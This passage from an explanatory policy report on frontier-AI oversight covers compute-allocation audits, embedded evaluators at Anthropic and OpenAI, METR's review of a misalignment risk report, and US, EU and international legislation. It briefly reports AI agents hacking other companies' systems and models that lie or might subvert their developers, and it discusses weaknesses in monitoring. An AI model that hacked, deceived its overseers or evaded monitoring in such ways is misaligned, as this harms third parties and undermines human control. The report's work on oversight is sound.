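| Staff first used the model on 3 March | Access logs, and a dated fingerprint of each saved copy of the weights | Earlier use of another checkpoint |

A fingerprint here is a short code that software calculates from the weights. It changes if anyone alters the weights. If the company files the code with an outsider on the day it saves the copy, an inspector can later confirm which version a project used.

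Other industries already keep records like these. Kierans and colleagues describe a standard for aircraft software that requires documentation throughout the software's life so that aviation authorities can audit it. They also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted even though operators followed formal procedures. Good records are therefore a start, but outsiders also need enough access to ask about things that nobody recorded.

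### Accounting for every chip

Dean and Larsen's compute cap relies on what they call verified compute allocation disclosures. The company first logs every job on its chips. For a research job, they want the log to record who is responsible, the type of chip, the hours, the code and the data. The log should also link the job to any AI agent that started it and to any jobs it launched, since one agent may start hundreds of experiments. For customers' work, the log should record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the results.

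The company then converts its different chips to one unit, such as an hour on an Nvidia H100. Suppose it spends 50,000 hours of newer chips on research and 800,000 hours of H100s on serving customers. If one newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 13.5 percent of the total. If it counts as 4, research takes 20 percent. Both ratios could be defensible, because the newer chip's advantage over the H100 depends on the number format. Whether the company had broken a 15 percent cap on research would therefore depend on the ratio, so the auditor should fix it in advance. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the ratio.

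Next, software and staff sort the jobs by purpose and estimate how much capacity stood idle, including spare chips and new ones not yet in use. The company publishes the totals with an account of its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute for all such projects is in the wrong category, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including some of it. The chance falls to 45 percent if the share is 2 percent. Readers would still have to spot the mistake from a short description.

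Finally, an independent auditor checks the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this work into confirming that the jobs in the log did what the company says and confirming that there are no jobs outside the log. The second task is harder because an auditor cannot inspect a job without knowing it exists, and has to look for signs such as electricity use that the logged jobs do not explain.

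Dean and Larsen would start by putting the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial statements or another channel with real liability for false reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

### Safety research that also improves models

Sorting the jobs is difficult because much research serves two purposes. Suppose a team trains a model to admit when it has not finished a task. Overseers can trust its reports more, and customers get a better product. For Dean and Larsen, any work that makes models more capable counts towards the cap, so this project counts in full.

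Other projects change category after they finish. When a team examines a model's internal activity to find out why it lies, the work doesn't make any model more capable until a colleague uses the findings to improve the next training recipe. Safety staff can use a hacking test to detect a danger, but researchers can also use the score to see which of two training methods works better. The company may already have published its totals before anyone uses the results this way. An auditor could follow the links in the log from the test to later training runs and ask for a correction.

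Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can gain much capability from work outside the cap. But if a very broad definition made every test for dangerous abilities count against a company's research allowance, the company would have a reason to test less. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want accounting rules that leave less room for gaming and do not discourage companies from reducing risk.

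### What an audit error of six points would mean

Dean and Larsen think a determined company could get around the basic version of their method. They believe that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even for such a company. If that means 6 percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for research, the most the law allows, could really be using 21 percent. It would then have 40 percent more compute for research than the cap permits. If the speed of research varies with the square root of compute, as assumed earlier, the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about eight and a half months instead of a year.

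A regulator could allow for the error by accepting only reports of 9 percent or less, but honest companies with accurate records would then lose 6 points of research for nothing. It would be fairer to let the margin depend on the quality of the audit. A company whose auditor could vouch for the figure to within 2 points could report up to 13 percent, and would have a good reason to keep better logs.

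Lifland argues that almost every limit on development, short of switching off the chips, needs these records. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an inspector would have to confirm that no internal job used the new model, that staff were not doing research with the version sold to customers, and that no chips were missing from the count. If the law pauses training until a safeguard is in place, someone has to be able to check that training has stopped. Even a rule that only requires monitoring depends on knowing that no model is running unmonitored.

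Lifland has only medium confidence in this argument. It is convincing for limits on pace, but an inspector can check how secure the weights are, or question a team about its own code, without knowing how the company divides its compute.

The accuracy an auditor needs also depends on the rule. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, an error of 6 percentage points is 60,000 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days. An audit accurate enough for a compute cap could therefore miss an entire frontier run under a rule that requires approval for each one. There is little practical experience with such audits. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it splits its compute but dropped a planned check of it.

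### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor can't tell from job logs whether managers ignored a warning or whether a safety team had time to finish its work. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and assess the training process as well as the finished models.

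According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun to receive this access by mid-October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people. They remain METR's employees but use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

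METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories defined beforehand, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. METR, for instance, may set its own priorities, but only within one large reinforcement learning run. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently,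 though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews. Under Apollo's rule, METR would have needed Anthropic's confirmation to publish anything from those interviews that it could not establish in another way.

Preparing material for outside reviewers can lead a company to discover problems before the reviewers find anything. Anthropic, for example, found the January break-in described earlier while collecting transcripts for METR. In the wider search that followed, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

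A small team could not do this by reading transcripts themselves. Six people working full time for four months, the size and length of Apollo's project at OpenAI, could read about 25,000 transcripts at ten minutes each. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches. They need to design and run some of these themselves, because if they examine only what the company's software has flagged, they will miss whatever it misses.

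Evaluators disagree about what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the companies' claims are still too vague for that. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and recognise when an evaluator has been too friendly to the company.

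One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A single transcript could disprove this, but no search could prove it, so if Apollo finds nothing, readers will need to know where it looked and how likely its methods were to find an attempt. Cotra wants this kind of evidence published.

### METR's review of the August risk report

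A review from October 2026 shows how much an outsider can assess from documents alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The review began before Anthropic granted METR employee-like access, and it relied only on the internal version of the report.

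Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

These judgements are compatible, as a calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a company's tests give a reassuring result for 95 percent of safe models but also for 70 percent of dangerous ones. After a reassuring result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 7.6 percent. If just 10 percent of dangerous models got a reassuring result, it would fall to 1.2 percent. With the weaker tests, nearly all the confidence has to come from other reasons, such as the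 model's inability to do much harm. That reason will not last as models improve, and better tests would have to replace it.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the argument for it. In its May review of the company's February report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator who recorded only whether the assessor agreed would have missed the more important finding both times.

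### What access, redactions and money do to independence

METR's terms with Anthropic have varied considerably within a few months. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had ten working days to test the model. The table compares this with two later assessments.

| Subject | What METR could examine | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
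|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and the model | Review and edit | METR approved the final summary |
| Misalignment (October) | The internal risk report | Veto and redact | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research (November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

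In October, Anthropic could have suppressed the whole review but let METR publish harsh criticism intact. The November terms gave METR much more access, yet its readers saw less of the evidence behind its conclusions. Formal rights are therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn. They still matter, because an assessor who knows that a company can veto a review may soften it in advance without anyone outside noticing.

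How much a company redacts seems to depend more on what is being assessed than on how much access the assessors have. In a pilot early in 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment concerned how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep such evidence from its rivals, but outsiders would need it to enforce any limit on pace.

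METR reduced the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An assessor can also judge the redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed it, and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Readers then know whether an outsider thought the redactions were justified, though they still have to trust that outsider.

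Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, sees little reason to think it is. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic, but admits that some of this chain is guesswork.

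METR's published work is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. It called a central part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate and found it plausible that the company had already crossed a warning threshold. But readers cannot know what a less friendly assessor would have found. Gyges points out that the ties would disqualify many accountants from a comparable audit. Appointing a second evaluator with different funders would help, particularly if both examined the same run, but their results would be comparable only if they used similar methods. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that inconsistent methods already make evaluations hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to the weights.

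Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Anthropic, by contrast, can withdraw METR's access. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help pay for the evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

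## Giving governments the power to require and to refuse

A law could give outside evaluators a right of entry that a company cannot withdraw, and it could let a government refuse to allow a model's release or even a training run. Lawmakers have to decide how much of this power to grant and how early in development officials may use it.

### Seven powers, from light to heavy

The lightest power is disclosure, which requires companies to publish what they do about risk. Notification requires a company to tell officials about a particular model or run. A required assessment makes the company judge the risk before it takes a given step, and inspection lets outsiders check that judgement against the records and the model itself. A power to block release lets the government stop a company from offering a model. Approval before training means a run may not start until an official agrees. Under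 licensing, a company may not develop such models without a permit, which the government can revoke.

| Power | Law or proposal that has it | Stage at which it acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | Mainly release, with some reports on internal use | In force |
| Notification | EU AI Act | When the developer knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | In force |
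| Required assessment | California's AB 1 | Before internal use and before release | Introduced |
| Inspection | EU AI Act | Mainly once the model is on the European market | In force |
| Power to block release | The federal FRONTIER Act | When a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe | Pending in the House |
| Approval before training | Belfield's plan for domestic regulation | Before the run | Academic proposal |
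| Licensing | Outline by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) | Before the company develops any such model | Never enacted |

The table ranks the powers by how much freedom a company loses, not by how early they take effect. Officials can receive a notice months before a power to block release would apply.

Blocking and approval also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If officials have only the power to block, the company can go ahead unless they act in time, whereas a company that needs approval has to wait. A small or slow agency will therefore let dangerous models through if it can only block, and hold up harmless ones if it must approve.

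Licensing gives the regulator power over the whole company. The senators' outline made the licence conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reports, and gave an independent body the right to audit. A regulator could then suspend the licence for poor security without having to prove that any one model was dangerous. But suspension may be too severe a penalty to use against a major developer, since it could cut off millions of customers.

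### What is already in force

The EU has the broadest powers now in force. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

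A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP or will do so, so the notice may be due before training ends. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the other duties. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, but the Act still binds it. Signatories write a safety framework, assess each model at set points during its development, and give the Commission a report by the time they release the model in Europe.

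These rules therefore cover training, but only for models intended for the European market. They largely do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research and never offers in Europe, even if that model helps to build the next product. The Act also exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Companies could cite this exemption to dispute how far the Commission may investigate an unfinished run.

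California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

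SB 53 is broad for a disclosure law, but it gives officials little power to act if they object to what a company discloses. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law does not let the state halt a training run or keep a model off the market.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the closest thing in either state's law to a power to refuse. Illinois has passed a similar law,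 SB 315.

Ordinary law can apply to earlier stages of a model's development than these statutes do, but only after something has gone wrong. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recently sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor models during testing, which led its agents to hack the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The case concerns conduct before release, which a law focused on products would miss. But a judgment may take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved.

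### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that lets developers submit models for government review before release. Khan (2026) describes the review as voluntary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. A company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so officials learn mainly about developers who are willing to share information.

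Anthropic published its proposals later that month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a plane. In the United States, a prototype aircraft normally needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before its first test flight, long before it carries passengers, so the comparison suggests an earlier check than the one Amodei proposed. The equivalent for AI would be permission to begin internal use, or even training.

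Anthropic's framework from the same month concentrates on published evidence. Developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, covering the models they sell and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

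Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to act on this evidence. In one, an agency could respond if the required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could bar the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk and require it to seek these remedies in court.

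A rule that lets the agency act only on other people's findings protects companies from political favouritism, but it also prevents the agency from acting when its own experts find a danger that an evaluator friendly to the developer overlooked. Anthropic suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would make evaluators less likely to miss such dangers.

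### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of the House introduced on 23 July. It would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later substantial changes to the model (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Larger developers would have more duties, ranging from publishing documentation to undergoing independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

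The bill also gives the Commerce Secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Because the risk must be imminent, the power is better suited to a model already attacking computer networks than to a planned training run whose result is uncertain.

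In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It differs from the other bill most in who decides. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the casualty and damage figures are the same in both, and under the draft the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

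| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Licensed verifiers | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

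Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The department also could not set standards for evaluators, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.

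There is good reason to involve a court, because an official who can suspend any model might use the power against a company that had annoyed the president. Hashim thinks Anthropic's own treatment by the executive branch explains the draft. But a court need not rule before a model is suspended. Anthropic's June framework mentions a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. The model would then stop within hours, and the company would still get its hearing. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, and with ways of handling failures of containment and automated research.

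Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in its framework. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of those ideas that left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. The draft departed from the June framework in places. The framework had suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and had opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised to revise the text.

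Unlike those two bills, one that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require the government itself to test models. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before offering them to the public, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

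### Amodei's five principles

By November, Amodei wanted the government to act earlier in development. His second essay on pacing outlines a law with five parts: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. These would cover every stage from the start of training to release, and the government could also block risky training.

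That is a large change in five months. The June proposals would let the government block deployment but gave it no power over whether a training run could start. Amodei wrote then that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that policymakers should not act before the evidence justified it. Over the following months, AI agents carried out the summer's break-ins, and signs emerged that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

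The five parts also depend on one another. A government that can refuse a run needs an assessment to base its decision on, and without evaluators inside the company, it would have to take that assessment largely on trust. The same evaluators are needed to confirm that staff are obeying a speed limit. If Congress adopted only the first two parts, which companies have resisted least, it would receive better reports but gain no control over the events they describe.

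Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and its last part is the least developed. A regulator told to control the pace of frontier AI development would have to decide how to measure progress, how fast to allow it, and what conditions must be met before it can speed up again. Companies and researchers still disagree about all three.

### Federal rules and state laws

A federal law could also remove existing state powers, which lawyers call preemption. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the broader draft.

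Khan's main worry about preemption is that Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, while the federal tests, definitions and certified assessors that would replace them will take years to build. In the meantime, companies might face neither set of rules. The definitions alone could cause a long delay. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until a working federal one replaces it.

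Differences in compute thresholds add to the problem. If a federal law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP displaced a state law with a threshold of 10^25, a developer whose models all fell between the two would lose its only regulator.

Amodei also now favors less federal preemption of state law. In November he wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under his proposal, states could go further in most areas, and a company that followed the federal rules would still be liable if it caused harm through carelessness. The draft that Anthropic had circulated weeks earlier would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI.

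### California's December bills

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced bills that go well beyond anything in force. The package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The two that have drawn the most attention are AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit the pace of development.

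AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower the threshold in SB 53 to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, as Mowshowitz explains. Developers would have to assess severe dangers before using a model internally. The state, not the company, would choose the embedded evaluators. In an emergency, the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release, but a company would not need permission to begin a training run.

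From 1 April 2027, SB 27 would impose the compute cap and waiting period on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. It would not require approval for individual runs. From July, the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, would have broad discretion to slow progress in other ways or to make companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety.

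The April start date is ambitious, because a California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. To take effect in April, the bill would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the new governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign it. The sponsors have also left blank the two most important numbers, the percentage of the cap and the length of the wait.

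Lifland and colleagues support the bill but recommend removing or revising its exemption for smaller models, which they consider a serious flaw. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less face neither the cap nor the wait, so a company could do its research with them. Suppose the wait is six months and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. A new model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP six months earlier. The company could use the new, exempt model immediately and would gain little by waiting for the older one.

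A developer could also pass work to start-ups. A small company may use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and its computing does not count towards the developer's cap. If the large developer then obtains the results, for instance through a purchase or a partnership, the limits will have achieved little.

Enforcement would start slowly. Companies would publish monthly reports on their compute, but nobody independent would have to verify them until 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. The regulator would have no auditing power of its own until then. Developers could also choose how to count operations, so a company with several types of chip could pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

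Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27, through court orders and civil fines. The maximum fine would be $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The percentage matters much more than the dollar figure. Anthropic's computing cost about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a daily fine of $1 million would add less than 1 percent to that cost. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 0.1 percent of revenue would be $50 million a day.

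### When the agency misses its deadline

Every power beyond disclosure depends on officials who can understand the information they receive. Khan examined this problem in OpenAI's proposal for federal law, published in early June. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI already tests models for companies that volunteer them.

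Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI failed to finish its evaluation by a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded. Developers would also have little reason to lobby for a larger agency, and a developer that expected a bad result could submit its model when it knew the evaluators were busy.

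To estimate roughly how many staff the reviews would need, suppose five developers each submit four models a year. Each of the 20 reviews takes eight weeks and a team of 12: two specialists for each of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, two engineers, a security reviewer and a team leader. On average, about three reviews would be under way at once (20 × 8 / 52 = 3.1).

Four teams may not be enough, because models do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives about a 54 percent chance that all four teams are busy when a new model arrives. With six teams, the chance falls to 11 percent. A review that starts more than four days late would miss a 60-day deadline, so an agency with four teams could miss nearly half its deadlines.

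Six teams need 72 reviewers at work. Allowing seven weeks a year for leave, illness and training, the agency would have to employ about 83. Adding one manager, lawyer or computing specialist for every two reviewers brings the total to about 125 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $50 million a year.

Khan estimates that the draft House legislation implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, which would cover this payroll and leave half for computing and secure facilities. But reviewers recruited from frontier companies could earn far more by staying there. If each staff member cost $1 million a year, the payroll would be $125 million, more than the whole budget. Khan also expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to strain the budget more than ordinary computing power.

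The same agency would struggle to review training and internal use as well. If each model needed separate reviews before training, internal use and release, 20 reviews would become 60. To keep the chance of a delay at about 11 percent, the agency would need 14 teams and about 290 people, costing $116 million at the lower salary. The staff would less than triple because a larger agency can even out busy and quiet periods. The cost is also small compared with the billions that each leading developer spends on computing.

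Even a well-funded agency would have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements with the companies. Khan accepts that the agency needs their expertise but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Because there are only about five developers to assess, she also thinks the government could do the work itself instead of building a market of private assessors. Private assessors make more sense when an agency has too many reviews to handle.

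What happens when an agency misses a deadline is a separate choice from how large its budget is. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. American merger law already works somewhat like this. Companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days, and officials who need longer can extend the wait by demanding more information. An AI agency might get one 30-day extension and then have to ask a court for more time. This would keep it from losing its chance to act because it was short of staff, and from delaying a model indefinitely.

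CAISI currently has no law of its own. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would give it one and make it permanent, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent CAISI would still need money and the power to demand access.

### International institutions

National rules cannot stop a developer in another country. In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI, Belfield proposes that each country regulate its own frontier developers, with risk assessments and approval before large training runs, reports on the use of data centres, and a further check before release. An International AI Agency would then inspect these national systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes.

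The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would penalise countries without a certified system by barring them from importing advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project, which Belfield thinks could be safer and more legitimate than development by a single company or state.

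Unlike many treaties, the chip agreement gives countries a practical reason to accept inspectors. It would work best on countries that must import chips and have few already. China can make some of its own and might see a project limited to American allies as an attempt to get ahead. Kaplan's disclosure about training compute also weakens the agreement, along with any other plan that depends on finding large training runs.

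*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speeds assumed earlier, a secret cluster at this limit would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

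But better algorithms would undermine even this limit. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards more general AI. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to verify, because a researcher can develop a new idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

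The United States and China have agreed in writing to far less. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei, who calls the channel a hotline, cites a White House fact sheet for it. The channel could help if, for example, American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide quickly whether this was an attack. But it doesn't limit training or give either country the right to inspect the other.

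Claims about the November meeting in Shenzhen rest mainly on what each side said afterwards. President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

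Such a written commitment has a precedent. In November 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi met, the White House published a statement that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even without inspectors, a written commitment gives each government something specific to hold the other to. Limits on training would also need inspectors, because a training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear test.

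## Weighing the burden of oversight against the risk

Audits, delays and a well-staffed agency all cost something, and economists have a standard test of whether a cost is worth paying. A measure passes if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the measure's cost:

Δp × L > C

Δp is the fall in the probability of the loss, L is the loss and C is the cost. If the loss is valued at $10 trillion, a delay costing $1 billion breaks even when it cuts that probability by 1 in 10,000. The table applies the same loss to other costs, the first three of which come from earlier examples.

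| Measure | Cost | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's one-hour halt | $20,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| A full outside review of one run | $5 million | 1 in 2 million |
| A year's payroll for a review agency | $50 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| A delayed training run | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A slowdown felt across the economy | $1 trillion | 1 in 10 |

Cheap measures are worth their cost on most views of the risk. Someone who thinks an outside review has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $10 trillion catastrophe should still pay $5 million for it, because the expected saving is $10 million. The serious disagreement is about the measures in the bottom rows of the table.

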